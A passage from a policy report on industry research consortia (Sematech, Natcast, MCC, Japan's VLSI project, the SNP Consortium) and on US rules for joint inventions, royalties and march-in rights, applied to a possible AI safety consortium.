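Sematech changed the equipment rule in 1991. Irwin and Klenow put the head start that remained at six to nine months.

The original rule hurt the suppliers that Sematech was trying to save. Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991, and a supplier that couldn't sell its best machine there for a year would have struggled to survive. But once Japanese chipmakers could buy the machines, the American members lost much of their advantage, as Rockwell, a member, told GAO. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that monitored the industry, warned that members would need a specific benefit, or outsiders would do just as well without paying.

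### What the Defense Department could do with the results

The statute let the Defense Department use Sematech's intellectual property, trade secrets and technical data "in the same manner as a participant". The department could also pass them to its contractors for defense work, but not to anyone for commercial use. For example, it could give a missile maker a Sematech method for making guidance chips, but it couldn't give the same method to a computer company for making cheaper PCs.

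These rights had some practical value. The NSA, which had its own chip factory, received 35 technical reports between 1987 and 1991. A Navy center saved considerable development time by using Sematech's etching technology.

DARPA told GAO that such transfers were a secondary aim. It mainly wanted a stronger domestic industry, since Sematech's members supplied about 70 percent of the semiconductors in the Defense Department's systems. The statute did not require the funding agreement to include royalties or repayment. The public was supposed to benefit from better weapons, a more secure supply of chips and the wider effects of a healthy industry.

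### The change of plan in 1989

Sematech's founders planned to spend more than 80 percent of the budget internally, mostly on building the Austin factory and using it to demonstrate advanced manufacturing. Then an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. By 1989 four of the top five equipment suppliers were Japanese, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1990). If the American suppliers failed, the members would depend on Japan for their machines as well.

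Sematech therefore moved money to the suppliers, raising its spending on projects with equipment makers from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. It cut its work on manufacturing methods and dropped testing, assembly and packaging. The Austin factory ended up running at only about 60 percent of capacity.

LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal from Sematech in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. The three companies complained that Sematech had shifted from developing better processes to giving money to equipment companies. LSI Logic and Harris also told GAO that their returns had been lower than they expected.

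GAO concluded that Sematech should have studied the suppliers' problems before it started, and that Sematech might then have built a cheaper factory. Sematech replied that a consortium has to be flexible. GAO seems to have been right on this point, since American suppliers had been losing market share since at least 1981. But a better initial plan would not necessarily have kept the members that left, because they might never have joined a consortium whose main purpose was to help suppliers.

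### What GAO concluded

In September 1992 GAO drew eight lessons for future consortia, in GAO's *Federal Research* (1992):

1. Companies should lead the consortium and pay at least half.
2. It should assess the whole industry, including suppliers, and set realistic milestones before it gets public money.
3. Senior executives should take an active part.
4. It should improve relations between manufacturers and suppliers, where that suits the industry.
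5. It should choose projects that help the industry as a whole.
6. It should find ways to give smaller companies some access.
7. Nobody should assume that better technology will create more American jobs.
8. The government should have criteria for ending its funding.

The seventh lesson reflected the members' growing foreign ties. Several were building factories in Europe or Asia, and IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba and Siemens.

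GAO based its judgment mostly on documents and on what participants and outsiders told it. Its two 1992 reports include these responses:

| Whom GAO asked | What they said |
|---|---|
| 13 of the 14 original members | Six were breaking even or better; two had first done so in 1991; two were disappointed; three gave no overall answer |
| 26 suppliers | 23 said relations with members had improved |
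| 19 former loaned staff | 14 found their time at Sematech valuable or very valuable |
| 10 chipmakers outside Sematech | Most had not joined because of the dues, and they had generally received slight benefits at most; five thought Sematech was helping the industry at least moderately |

Suppliers that hoped for contracts had reason to praise Sematech, and members were judging their own investment. The outsiders had less reason to praise it, yet half of them still thought it was helping. Some members estimated large benefits; Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million in return for about $17 million a year. But nobody knew what the same companies would have achieved without Sematech.

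### What happened to research spending

Irwin and Klenow tried to answer part of that question by comparing members with nonmembers, using financial data on 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's original 14 members. They estimated how membership changed the share of sales that a company spent on research, after allowing for its earlier spending, its age, lasting differences between companies, and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

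The study considered two ways that Sematech might have worked. Members could have used it to avoid duplication, which would have lowered their total spending. If 14 companies would each have spent $1 million testing the same machine, one joint test would save them $13 million and teach them just as much. Or members could have used it to commit to research that none of them would have paid for alone, because rivals would have copied the results. That would have raised their total spending.

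Irwin and Klenow found that members' R&D spending fell by between 1 and 1.8 percent of sales, or about $300 million a year. They took this as evidence that members were avoiding duplicate research, but argued that doing so doesn't justify a subsidy because companies already have a profit motive to avoid duplication.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, the economists Flamm and Wang (2003) reexamined the data and found serious problems with the study. They could not reproduce many of its results, and it had swapped the labels on two sets of estimates. One published reduction of 1.04 percentage points came out as 0.01 when they recalculated it. Twelve of the study's 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips, and only about a dozen made a broad range of chips, as Sematech's members did.

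When Flamm and Wang compared members only with other broad chipmakers, most estimates still suggested savings, but none was statistically significant. When they added more specialized chipmakers and gave larger companies more weight, they found a statistically significant reduction in research spending, equal to about 1.5 percent of sales. So members probably saved on research, but $300 million is a rough estimate.

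Flamm and Wang also disputed what a fall in spending would mean. Suppose two companies must each finish the same three preliminary projects before starting on their own products. If neither can afford all of this alone, sharing the preliminary work may lead both to start projects they would otherwise have abandoned. Sharing can therefore increase research as well as reduce it. A subsidy can also be worthwhile even when nobody copies the results, because inventors rarely capture all the value their inventions create for customers. So Irwin and Klenow's estimate isn't enough to determine whether the government should have paid.

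### Why the industry's recovery proves little

American chipmakers recovered, with their share of the world market rising from 34.9 percent in 1990 to 36.5 percent in 1991, according to figures GAO took from the research firm Dataquest. VLSI Research credited Sematech with helping to narrow the gap with Japan in yield, the percentage of working chips a factory gets from each silicon wafer. American yields rose from 60 percent in 1987 to 84 percent in 1991, while Japanese yields rose from 79 to 93 percent.

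The timing doesn't entirely fit, though. Seven of the 24 points that American factories gained came in 1988, and Sematech did not dedicate its own factory until that November. The industry's profits also began to recover in 1988, when the research had hardly started.

The dollar had also fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement with Japan had reduced foreign competition. The market was shifting from memory chips toward microprocessors. AT&T also warned GAO that American chipmakers usually held their market share in recessions and lost it when demand recovered. Sematech may well have helped, but the industry's recovery would probably have looked similar if its effect had been small.

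### How federal funding ended

The government originally committed to five years of funding, without saying how it would decide when to stop. In 1992 GAO suggested that the government could stop when American chipmakers had caught up with Japan or when more money would no longer help American jobs, or that it could reduce its share each year. Sematech's officials suggested continuing until one of the largest members left because it was no longer benefiting enough.

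DARPA wanted to give Sematech $80 million in fiscal 1993 and then make it compete with universities and individual companies for project money. Ten of the 12 remaining members said or indicated they would not pay the difference. Congress renewed the funding in 1993 but never set criteria for ending it, and GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

In mid-1994, Sematech announced that it would not seek matching federal funds after fiscal 1997. Irwin and Klenow cite reports that industry and government had implicitly agreed from the start that the subsidy would end after ten years if Sematech succeeded. Flamm and Wang date the end of the funding to fiscal 1996.

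After the government stopped paying half the costs, the members kept paying, and paid more than before. This is better evidence of Sematech's value to them than the answers they gave while the government was sharing the costs.

Sematech also stopped being purely American. It turned away NEC and Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, but in 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on technology for larger silicon wafers. By 2003, under the name International Sematech, it had eight American and five foreign members.

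### Natcast, the intended successor

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of government and companies for research and prototyping. The Biden administration planned for a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run it. The center was supposed to fill the gap between small experiments in university laboratories and research on a company's own production line.

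Natcast's *Core Membership* (2024) offered organizations access to the center's facilities, research programs and other members. Organizations that did no chip research but wanted to help with training, investment or professional services could become affiliates, according to Natcast's *Affiliate Membership* (2024). Natcast's *Download Our Intellectual Property Policy* describes an initial policy for early research, with more terms to follow as the center opened facilities and started other programs. Only members could read the policy, so a company still deciding whether to join couldn't easily see the license terms or who would own the results.

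Natcast planned three large facilities, in New York, California and Arizona. Imec, a Belgian research center, inspired some of the people involved. Imec began in 1984 with only government money, but by 2024 industry provided 75 percent of its budget, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025).

The Department of Commerce awarded Natcast up to $6.3 billion to operate the center. They signed a long-term agreement on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office. The agreement also covered a chip-packaging facility, and Lutnick later valued the whole agreement at more than $7.4 billion.

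On 25 August 2025, Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the agreement was void. Federal law lets an agency create a corporation to act on its behalf only if Congress has specifically authorized it. The CHIPS Act authorized the center but, in Lutnick's view, not a separate corporation to run it. He also objected that the agreement required the government to pay in advance and limited its right to cancel for ten years.

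The Justice Department supported this reading. It acknowledged that it had informally told the Biden administration that the plan was lawful, but said its earlier reasoning had been wrong. Among those who had overseen Natcast, some thought the Commerce Department had too little control over it, while a former board member thought the department had too much, because it could veto any of Natcast's programs.

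Natcast laid off most of its staff, and the government canceled the three facilities. One former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years on the project "only to have it go away". The official expected many of them not to engage with whatever replaced it.

Natcast and Sematech differed in ways that help explain why only one of them outlived its federal money:

| | Sematech | Natcast |
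|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Congress authorized grants to it by name | Congress authorized the center but named no operator |
| Funding | Members paid at least half | Almost all federal, according to Lutnick |
| Federal commitment | Five years at first, later renewed | Ten years |
| When federal money ended | Members paid more and carried on | It laid off most of its staff |

The comparison is a little unfair to Natcast, which had only about two years to attract members. Sematech had about ten years before its subsidy ended, and imec took decades to get most of its money from industry. But the agreement meant to protect Natcast from politics could not do so while one government department provided nearly all its income.

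The law still provides for the center, but the Commerce Department now runs it mainly as a source of grants to individual companies. NIST accepts research proposals of at least $10 million and may ask for royalties or a share of revenue in return. In July 2026 the department signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries, and would receive minority stakes in return (Jamison, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, 2026). Further awards of up to $389 million for four firms followed in October (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). In November the department signed a final award of up to $38 million for a single company, Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

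These projects may produce useful technology, and the department can start them faster than it could build a national laboratory. But they are no substitute for a place where competing chipmakers work on common problems. The former official told Zhang that American chip companies still do much of that work at imec, in Belgium.

### Which of Sematech's conditions hold for AI

The advisory council's 1989 report attributed the government's participation in Sematech to an unusual combination of circumstances. People widely agreed that chips mattered to the country's military and economic strength. The industry was large, and its biggest companies took part. The research was also far enough from finished products for rivals to share it, but close enough to be useful soon. AI clearly matters to military and economic strength too, and its largest companies already work with governments. The other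 conditions apply less well to AI.

American AI companies face a weaker common foreign rival than the chipmakers did. By 1987 Japan had already overtaken the American chipmakers, which were losing customers to the same Japanese companies. Chinese developers make strong AI models, but the US center rated GLM-5.2 close to older American ones. OpenAI's most immediate competitor is probably Anthropic or Google. Fear of China could still persuade American companies to cooperate on security, since all of them would suffer if a foreign government stole their models, but it gives them less reason to help each other build better models. The UK institute can't appeal to a shared national interest in the same way, because most of the companies it works with are American.

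AI companies don't share a struggling supplier base either. They do buy from some of the same suppliers, most obviously Nvidia, but Nvidia doesn't need a consortium's help. The closest equivalent to Sematech's equipment makers may be the small organizations that build evaluations, attack safeguards and audit models. A consortium could pay them to develop tests that every developer needs, as Sematech paid for better machines. Developers might be less enthusiastic than chipmakers, who got more working chips from better machines, because they may learn from a better test that they have to delay a launch.

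AI companies could pool some research, such as measuring uplift, which resembles Sematech's common procedure for checking equipment. But chipmakers could share manufacturing methods and still compete on chip design. AI companies would find it harder to share training methods and still compete, because those methods largely determine how good a model is. They would probably hold back much more than AT&T did.

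When a small developer free rides on a safety test that others paid for, the public benefits, so the government should want the test to spread quickly. A one-year head start for members would be a bad rule for a method of detecting whether a model helps with biological weapons. But companies may not pay for safety research without some private benefit. This is a reason for the government to pay a larger share of the costs than it did at Sematech, or for members to get something else, such as early advice on their own models.

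Money would also give a government less influence over AI companies than it gave over Sematech in 1988. DARPA could get a better plan from Sematech because it was about to fund half the budget. The largest AI companies spend so much that $100 million a year would not change their plans. Governments have more to offer in classified knowledge than in money.

AI companies would also find it harder to lend staff. Sematech relied on engineers who worked with and learned from competitors' employees for two years, then returned to their employers. An AI researcher on loan would know secrets worth far more than the researcher's salary, and could join a rival when the loan ended. Sematech promised not to hire loaned staff without their employer's consent, but such a promise would not stop another member from hiring them.

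## How other consortia share findings among members

Companies in a research consortium would like to see their rivals' findings and keep their own private. Sematech eased this conflict by giving members results before outsiders and by concentrating on manufacturing methods. Other consortia have tried different rules, from showing each member only the results it paid for to publishing everything for free.

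### When contributing pays

Suppose five companies make similar products. Each can carry out one research project that costs $6 million and produces a finding worth $3 million to every company that has it. No company would do its project alone, because it would lose $3 million. If all five do their projects and share the findings, each gets $15 million worth of findings for $6 million and comes out $9 million ahead.

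Now suppose the consortium publishes everything at once. A company that skips its project still gets the other four findings, worth $12 million, and pays nothing. Holding back is $3 million better than contributing, and if every company reasons this way there will be nothing to share. Different rules change the choice facing one company, assuming the other four contribute:

| Rule | Gain from contributing | Gain from holding back | Better choice |
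|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the findings at once | $9 million | $12 million | Hold back |
| Only contributors see them | $9 million | Nothing | Contribute |
| Others wait until the findings have lost half their value | $9 million | $6 million | Contribute |
| The same wait, but contributors also pay $4 million in dues | $5 million | $6 million | Hold back |
| Everyone sees them at once, but a public funder pays $4 million of each project | $13 million | $12 million | Contribute |

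A delay works here if it reduces the findings' value by more than a quarter, but high dues can cancel its effect. Requiring contributions gives the strongest incentive but is hard to enforce, because a company can hand over its second-best work.

The example so far ignores competition for customers. Suppose one of the five already has a much better production recipe, and sharing it would let each of the four rivals take $4 million of its profits. The company would lose $16 million to gain findings worth $12 million, so it would stay out even if only contributors could see the results.

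Leaks of findings between companies also affect how much an industry spends on research. Kenneth Flamm, who reexamined the Sematech data, said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) that companies which set their research budgets together tend to spend more if findings spread easily and less if they hardly spread.

### What happens when partners are rivals

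The best evidence on rivalry comes from the Advanced Technology Program, which NIST ran until 2007. The program paid half the cost of joint research projects between companies. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) uses a 2004 survey of 397 firms in 142 of these ventures, all of which began between 1991 and 2001.

Only 22 percent of the firms had earned any revenue from new products from the ventures, and total revenue was about 9 percent of the project budgets. Thirty-one percent said new intellectual property from the venture was not protected. Firms with this problem obtained fewer patents than the economists would otherwise have expected.

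Adams and Link concluded that too many of the partners were potential competitors. The firms did research together but developed products separately, so they lost the benefit of combining their skills in product development. A supplier and its customer have less reason to develop products separately, since a better machine benefits both.

The study has some limits. A fifth of the projects were still running, and the revenue figures leave out most of the benefit to the public. The economists compared ventures with each other rather than with similar firms that had worked alone, so their results are better evidence about why some ventures did worse than about whether the firms should have cooperated at all.

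### Four sets of rules

| Consortium | Money | Who saw the results | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), US, from 1982 | About $55 million a year in 1992, almost all private | Companies that funded the program concerned | Held by MCC, which licensed them to the program's sponsors first |
| VLSI project, Japan, 1976–1980 | 70 billion yen ($288 million), 43 percent of it government loans | Researchers in the joint laboratory; little passed between the separate ones | Held by the project's association, and open to American licensees from 1980 |
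| SNP Consortium, international, from 1999 | About $45 million from companies and a charity | Everyone at the same time | None on the shared data |
| Accelerating Medicines Partnership, US, from 2014 | $230 million planned over five years, public and private | The project teams, then outside researchers | Companies could patent drugs they later developed |

### MCC: access by program

William Norris, who ran the computer maker Control Data, led the founding of MCC in response to Japanese competition. It began with ten companies and soon had about 20. The members chose four research programs: computer-aided design, software, advanced computer architecture (which included artificial intelligence), and packaging (how chips are housed and connected). Each member had to fund at least one program and could see results only from the programs it funded, according to *The Organization of Research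 Corporations and Researcher Ability* (Cassiman, 1998).

This rule let a company avoid paying for research it didn't want, and kept other members from reading the results for free. It also meant that a company that funded only the packaging program had no right to a useful finding from the software program.

MCC had more trouble getting good staff from its members. It had planned to draw about three-quarters of its professionals from them, which would have made it easier to carry results back, but too few of the candidates they nominated were good enough to run the programs. By the mid-1980s only about 15 percent of the researchers came from member companies. *Research Collaboration in Japan* (Samuels 1987) describes this as a common American pattern, in which companies seldom release key people and the joint venture hires from outside. Members then learn about the work through visits and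 reports. MCC's first chief executive, Bobby Inman, compared this to sipping the technology through a long straw.

Hiring outsiders also had an advantage. Cassiman argues that a consortium can attract better researchers than a single company because no one member has much reason to monitor them closely, which gives them more freedom. In its first five years, MCC lost only about 3 percent of its research staff a year, compared with an average of 10 percent at American companies. In 1987 the members put managers of their product divisions in charge of dealings with MCC. These managers wanted results within one to three years, and turnover rose to 20 percent. It reached 30 percent in 1990, when a new chief executive began treating each program as a separate profit center.

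This fits Cassiman's theory, but over the same period the Japanese threat had receded and the members' budgets had tightened. The divisions' impatience was also understandable, since MCC had planned its research over six to ten years. By November 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs*, researchers working on how people use computers had delivered editing and graphics tools, while those working on parallel processing had delivered only reports on their ideas.

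The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) found that some MCC members worried about the lack of technology they could sell, and that the consortium's large share of outside staff seemed to have made it harder to pass on results. MCC's board voted to dissolve it in 2000.

### Japan's VLSI project: joint and separate laboratories

In 1975 Japanese politicians feared that IBM would soon sell computers built with very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting a very large number of components on one chip. The ruling party proposed a joint laboratory. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) recounts how Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba objected but agreed in order to get the government's money.

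The project's association assigned "common and basic" research to the joint laboratory, which worked mainly on drawing finer circuits and improving silicon crystals. It assigned applied research to two groups of companies with their own laboratories. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric formed one group, and NEC and Toshiba formed the other. The group laboratories were spread across company sites and exchanged little information.

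The joint laboratory had about 100 researchers, most of them on loan for the full four years. Its manager, Yasuo Tarui, came from a government laboratory. He listed the researchers he wanted and asked the companies to lend them, so the companies could not just send whoever they could spare. He put employees of different companies on each of the six teams, although the team leader's company usually supplied the majority.

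Cooperation still took a lot of effort. The companies spent about six months arguing over where to put the laboratory and about a year choosing research topics. Once the laboratory opened, around 40 researchers met once or twice a month to discuss results, and on Saturdays every team opened its rooms to the others. The managing director, Masato Nebashi, drank with the researchers so often that one participant called his method "management by whisky". The companies continued to evaluate their own employees, which reassured people who worried about losing touch with their employers. All of these employees returned to their companies when the project ended.

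The association filed more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them by researchers in the joint laboratory. Inventors from different companies shared 16 percent of the applications, while 58 percent had a single applicant. Tarui thought the 16 percent showed significant interaction. Patents probably understate the interaction, because a researcher can use a colleague's advice without making the colleague a co-inventor. Even so, 16 percent is a modest share for a project meant to get rivals working together.

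Japanese chipmakers became less dependent on foreign machines. Imports fell from 70–80 percent of Japan's chipmaking equipment market in the project's early years to about 50 percent in 1980. It is hard to say how much of this came from sharing. Each year the project spent two or three times what the five companies could probably have spent on chip research themselves, so they might have made rapid progress with the same money in separate laboratories.

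The benefits may also have been uneven. Samuels cites a participant who said that the weakest companies gained the most, which is what strong companies fear when they join. American companies complained that they could not use the project's patents, and in January 1980 Japan's trade ministry agreed to let them buy licenses. Japan returned to this model when its chip industry slumped in the 1990s, launching what Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, calls an armada of similar projects.

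### The SNP Consortium: open release

A single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a place where one letter of the genetic code commonly differs between people. Researchers use SNPs as markers to find genes that affect disease or the response to a drug. In the late 1990s several companies were collecting SNPs in private databases and seeking patents on them. Drug companies risked having to pay many owners before they could study a disease.

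In April 1999, ten drug companies joined the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to build a free map of SNPs, which are single-letter differences in DNA between people. Each company paid about $3 million and the charity about $14 million. Academic laboratories did most of the work, including the Sanger Centre in Britain and the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts. The consortium released SNPs in batches, and its members saw them no earlier than anyone else. It also filed patent applications, which it did not intend to turn into patents, to record when it had found each SNP and make it harder for someone else to claim the discovery later.

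The members had reasons to contribute even though an outside company could use the whole map without paying. Contributing looks irrational in the simple example above because that example assumes the others will go ahead regardless, but a large drug company could reasonably have feared that the project would fail without its contribution. The $3 million was also little compared with the possible cost of licensing private data, and the members expected to compete on drugs, for which the map was only a starting point.

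The consortium had aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. By February 2001 it and the public Human Genome Project had published a map of 1.42 million. Some of these would have become public without the consortium, since the genome project was finding SNPs too.

A related case provides better evidence on the value of open genetic data. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that the company Celera had sequenced first, and sold access to, with genes already in the public domain. In a 2013 study, she estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. She studied gene sequences rather than SNPs, and a free SNP map may not have as large an effect. But her study has a comparison group, which accounts of most consortia lack.

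### The Accelerating Medicines Partnership: shared data with a public funder

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began this partnership in February 2014 with ten drug companies and several nonprofits. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, also took part. The first projects covered Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, and the autoimmune diseases rheumatoid arthritis and lupus.

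The partners wanted to find better drug targets, molecules in the body that a medicine could act on. Companies often spend years on a target before finding that it has little effect on the disease, and several may make the same mistake without telling each other. In the partnership, scientists from the companies and NIH planned the research together and shared samples, data and analyses.

The companies agreed not to use a discovery in their own drug programs until the project had made the underlying data public, so they gave up the kind of head start that Sematech had used to reward its members. The companies still had some advantages over outsiders, since they helped choose which tissues and diseases to study and their scientists understood the data well by the time it was released. Outside researchers could get much of the data through online portals but had to apply for access to sensitive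 patient data.

The Alzheimer's project has proposed hundreds of candidate targets. That number is useful as a count of output, but it is a weak measure of success because most candidate targets never lead to a medicine, and researchers might have found many of them without the partnership. NIH and the companies thought well enough of the arrangement to extend it to other diseases, including Parkinson's.

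A charity or government paid much of the cost of both medical consortia, which made openness easier for the companies to accept. Such funders also have a reason to insist on publication, since they want as many researchers as possible to use the results.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that meet to discuss research can also discuss prices, or agree to delay a technology that none of them wants to pay for. Under American antitrust law, some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, are illegal regardless of their effects. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses an antitrust case normally has to pay three times the harm it caused (treble damages).

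In the early 1980s, companies could not be sure how a court would treat joint research. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled at a National Research Council symposium that fear of antitrust law had kept chipmakers from discussing their work with each other except at certain conferences.

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. It required courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and let companies limit their antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of triple damages, by registering a venture. In 1993 Congress extended this protection to joint production.

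MCC was the first consortium to register, according to *R&D consortia and technology transfer* (Gibson, Smilor and Avery, 1989). To register, a consortium notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and it must also notify them of later changes. For example, a 1999 Federal Register notice reported that Texas Instruments had become an MCC shareholder and Boeing an associate member.

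The Act reduced the risk of joint research but did not give companies immunity. They can still lose a case under the rule of reason, and registering a laboratory doesn't protect a side agreement on prices. It is also unclear how many consortia formed because of the Act. The National Academies reported a general assumption that it had encouraged them, but MCC started two years before the Act passed.

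### The chip industry's complaint

Companies also have to work out what each consortium's rules mean for them. In 2018 NIST asked how the government could get more use out of federally funded research. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), which represents American chip companies, replied that federal consortia differed in almost every aspect of how they operated, including membership benefits, rights to inventions, and rules on contributing staff or equipment instead of cash. It said companies considering several consortia struggled to compare what they would get, and their lawyers had to study each agreement separately.

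Negotiations over intellectual property were historically the most contentious part of setting up a consortium, and often delayed its launch. The association described what its members considered good practice:

- A company keeps what it developed outside the consortium, and members jointly own what they develop together.
- Top-tier members get a permanent, free, nonexclusive license to everything the consortium produces.
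- Lower-tier members get the same kind of license, but only for projects they directly support.

Some consortia had considered cutting off a member's access to all results as soon as it left, but the association said prospective members typically saw this as a "deal breaker". The rule would discourage members from quitting but make joining riskier, because a company that built a product around a shared finding could never safely leave. Sematech had instead required two years' notice, which protected its budget and let departing members keep what they had learned.

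The association also worried that a competitor could use the Freedom of Information Act to get trade secrets that a company had given to a federal project. It wanted the rules to state more clearly that such secrets were exempt. It proposed that companies, universities and government write a model agreement for new consortia to adapt, and accepted that some variation was reasonable.

The letter represents the views of large companies that want broad rights to use results. A small supplier or a university might prefer different terms. But standard agreements would help them too, since they are least able to pay a lawyer to review each new agreement.

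### What companies share readily

Companies share a finding most readily when it remains valuable after their rivals have it. A test method can even become more valuable, because customers and suppliers can then compare results from different laboratories. Reference data such as the SNP map are also easy to share, since a company still has to turn them into a product.

Companies have less reason to hide faults in materials or equipment they all use. The managers of the VLSI laboratory chose some problems that affected every team, such as silicon wafers that warped. A chipmaker gained little by keeping the cause of warping secret if its suppliers needed the same information to make flatter wafers. A company is less willing to disclose a fault in its own product, because customers may leave or sue before it can fix the problem.

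Product designs and production recipes lose much of their value when competitors learn them. For this reason, the VLSI project's members left applied work to separate laboratories, and the firms Adams and Link studied developed their products alone. Samuels cites a 1972 study of British research associations which found that firms were least interested in cooperating when the work was nearly ready to sell or had no obvious use.

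A finding can move from one category to the other. In electronics, a technique that gives one company an advantage can quickly become something every competitor needs. A company that refuses to share a recipe this year might agree to release it in two years, when it has a better one.

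## Who owns joint inventions and how royalties are divided in US law

Private companies that form a consortium can agree on almost any patent terms, but a federal laboratory has less freedom because Congress has set many of the terms.

### Four questions about one invention

If staff at the US center and engineers at an AI company together invent a tool that detects when an attacker has hijacked an AI agent, they have to answer four questions: who owns the tool, who may use it, who gets paid, and who may see the data behind it. Owning the tool doesn't settle the other questions, since the government can use some company-owned patents for free and a laboratory's patent may never earn anything.

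The answers depend mostly on who employed the inventor and who paid for the work:

| | Federal employee, working under a CRADA | Company partner's employee, working under a CRADA | University or contractor with federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Normally the government | The company | The university or contractor, if it chooses to |
| Who may use it | The government and its licensees; the partner can choose an exclusive license | The company, its licensees and normally the government | The owner, its licensees and the government |
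| Who gets paid | The laboratory, which gives the inventors a share | The company | The owner; a university shares the money with its inventors |
| Who may see the data | The laboratory can keep results confidential for up to five years | The government can't disclose the company's trade secrets | Depends on the grant or contract |

The hijacking detector falls under the first two columns, so the government and the company would each own a share. Under general US patent law, co-owners can use or sell an invention without each other's permission and without paying each other, unless they have agreed otherwise. The company could therefore put the detector in its products without a license. It would need an exclusive license to stop the government from licensing the detector to rivals.

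### The Bayh-Dole Act

Before 1980, the government usually owned the inventions from research it funded. Federal agencies held about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them, according to figures quoted in Palmer (2026), *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*. Some of those patents were probably worthless, but universities also had little reason to look for practical uses for inventions they didn't own.

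The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal funding. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, the recipient must report the invention to the agency that funded it, and then has a reasonable time to decide whether to keep ownership. Federal policy has since extended much the same terms to larger contractors. An agency can set different terms in some cases, such as when a foreign government controls the recipient.

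In return, the government can use the invention without paying a royalty. For example, if a university used a federal grant to invent a better way of finding jailbreaks, the US center could use it for free, but an AI company would have to pay whatever royalty it negotiated with the university.

Universities now own about 60 percent of the patents on federally supported inventions, and the government owns about 9 percent. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the Act, estimates that commercializing federally funded research at universities and nonprofits produced $3.3 trillion in economic output between 1996 and 2025. That estimate relies on self-reported data and doesn't show how much of the output would have occurred under the old rules.

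### March-in rights and the dispute over price

The government also keeps march-in rights over these inventions. If the owner of a patent is not serving the public in certain ways, the agency that funded the research can make the owner license it to someone else, and can grant the license itself if the owner refuses. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) lists the four grounds on which an agency can do this:

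1. The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
2. People have a health or safety need that the owner or its licensee is not reasonably meeting.
3. The owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
4. An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture mainly in the United States, or never made the promise and has no waiver.

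No agency has used march-in rights. Agencies have received about a dozen requests, mostly from people who wanted cheaper drugs or other medical products, and refused them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year. The health department refused one of these requests in 2023 because the drug was widely available and the department expected the procedure to take too long to be of much use before the patents expired.

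The Act does not mention price, but it defines practical use to include making an invention's benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". Supporters of cheaper drugs argue that a price most people can't afford is not a reasonable term. The National Institutes of Health has rejected march-in requests based on price alone when patients could get the drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Analysis of March-In Rights Guidance Marks a Sad Day for the GAO* (2026) argues that GAO should have stressed more that the law doesn't authorize march-in over price. No court has had to decide whether "reasonable terms" covers price. The phrase seems broad enough, though Congress could easily have made price a fifth ground for march-in if it had wanted agencies to police it.

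In December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price under the first two grounds, but the draft did not define an unreasonable price. NIST received 51,762 comments that took a side, and about 91 percent supported the draft, mostly because of drug prices. All 52 comments from universities opposed it. The universities argued that companies and investors would avoid their inventions if an agency might later object to the product's price.

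GAO found that the draft had stalled. As of December 2025, NIST had no timeline for finishing it, partly because agencies disagreed and partly because the new administration's priorities had changed. GAO could not determine whether the universities' fears were justified, because no agency has ever exercised march-in rights.

The guidance would probably have done less for drug prices than its supporters hoped. Many drugs have several patents, and a competitor needs permission to use all of them. One study that GAO reviewed found that of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022, 68 had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, but only 18 were covered entirely by such patents.

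March-in rights can give the government leverage even if it never uses them. In August 2025 Lutnick wrote to Harvard University to announce a review of its federally funded patents and the start of a march-in process. The law firm Jones Day, in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), takes this as a sign that the administration will threaten march-in for reasons other than price. The threat could affect computing as well as medicine, because 13,720 of the 129,643 federally supported patents that GAO counted involve computer technology. An AI company that licenses a university's patent could therefore be caught in a dispute between the university and the government that is unrelated to the company's product.

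### What a CRADA requires

Congress gave CRADAs their own rules in 1986, separate from those for grants and ordinary research contracts. The current rules are in the U.S. Code under *Cooperative research and development agreements*.

**Choosing a partner.** A laboratory's director can sign agreements with companies, universities, nonprofits, state governments and other federal agencies. The director must give special consideration to small businesses and prefer companies that promise to manufacture mainly in the United States. If the partner is foreign-controlled, the director should consider whether its home government lets American organizations make similar agreements.

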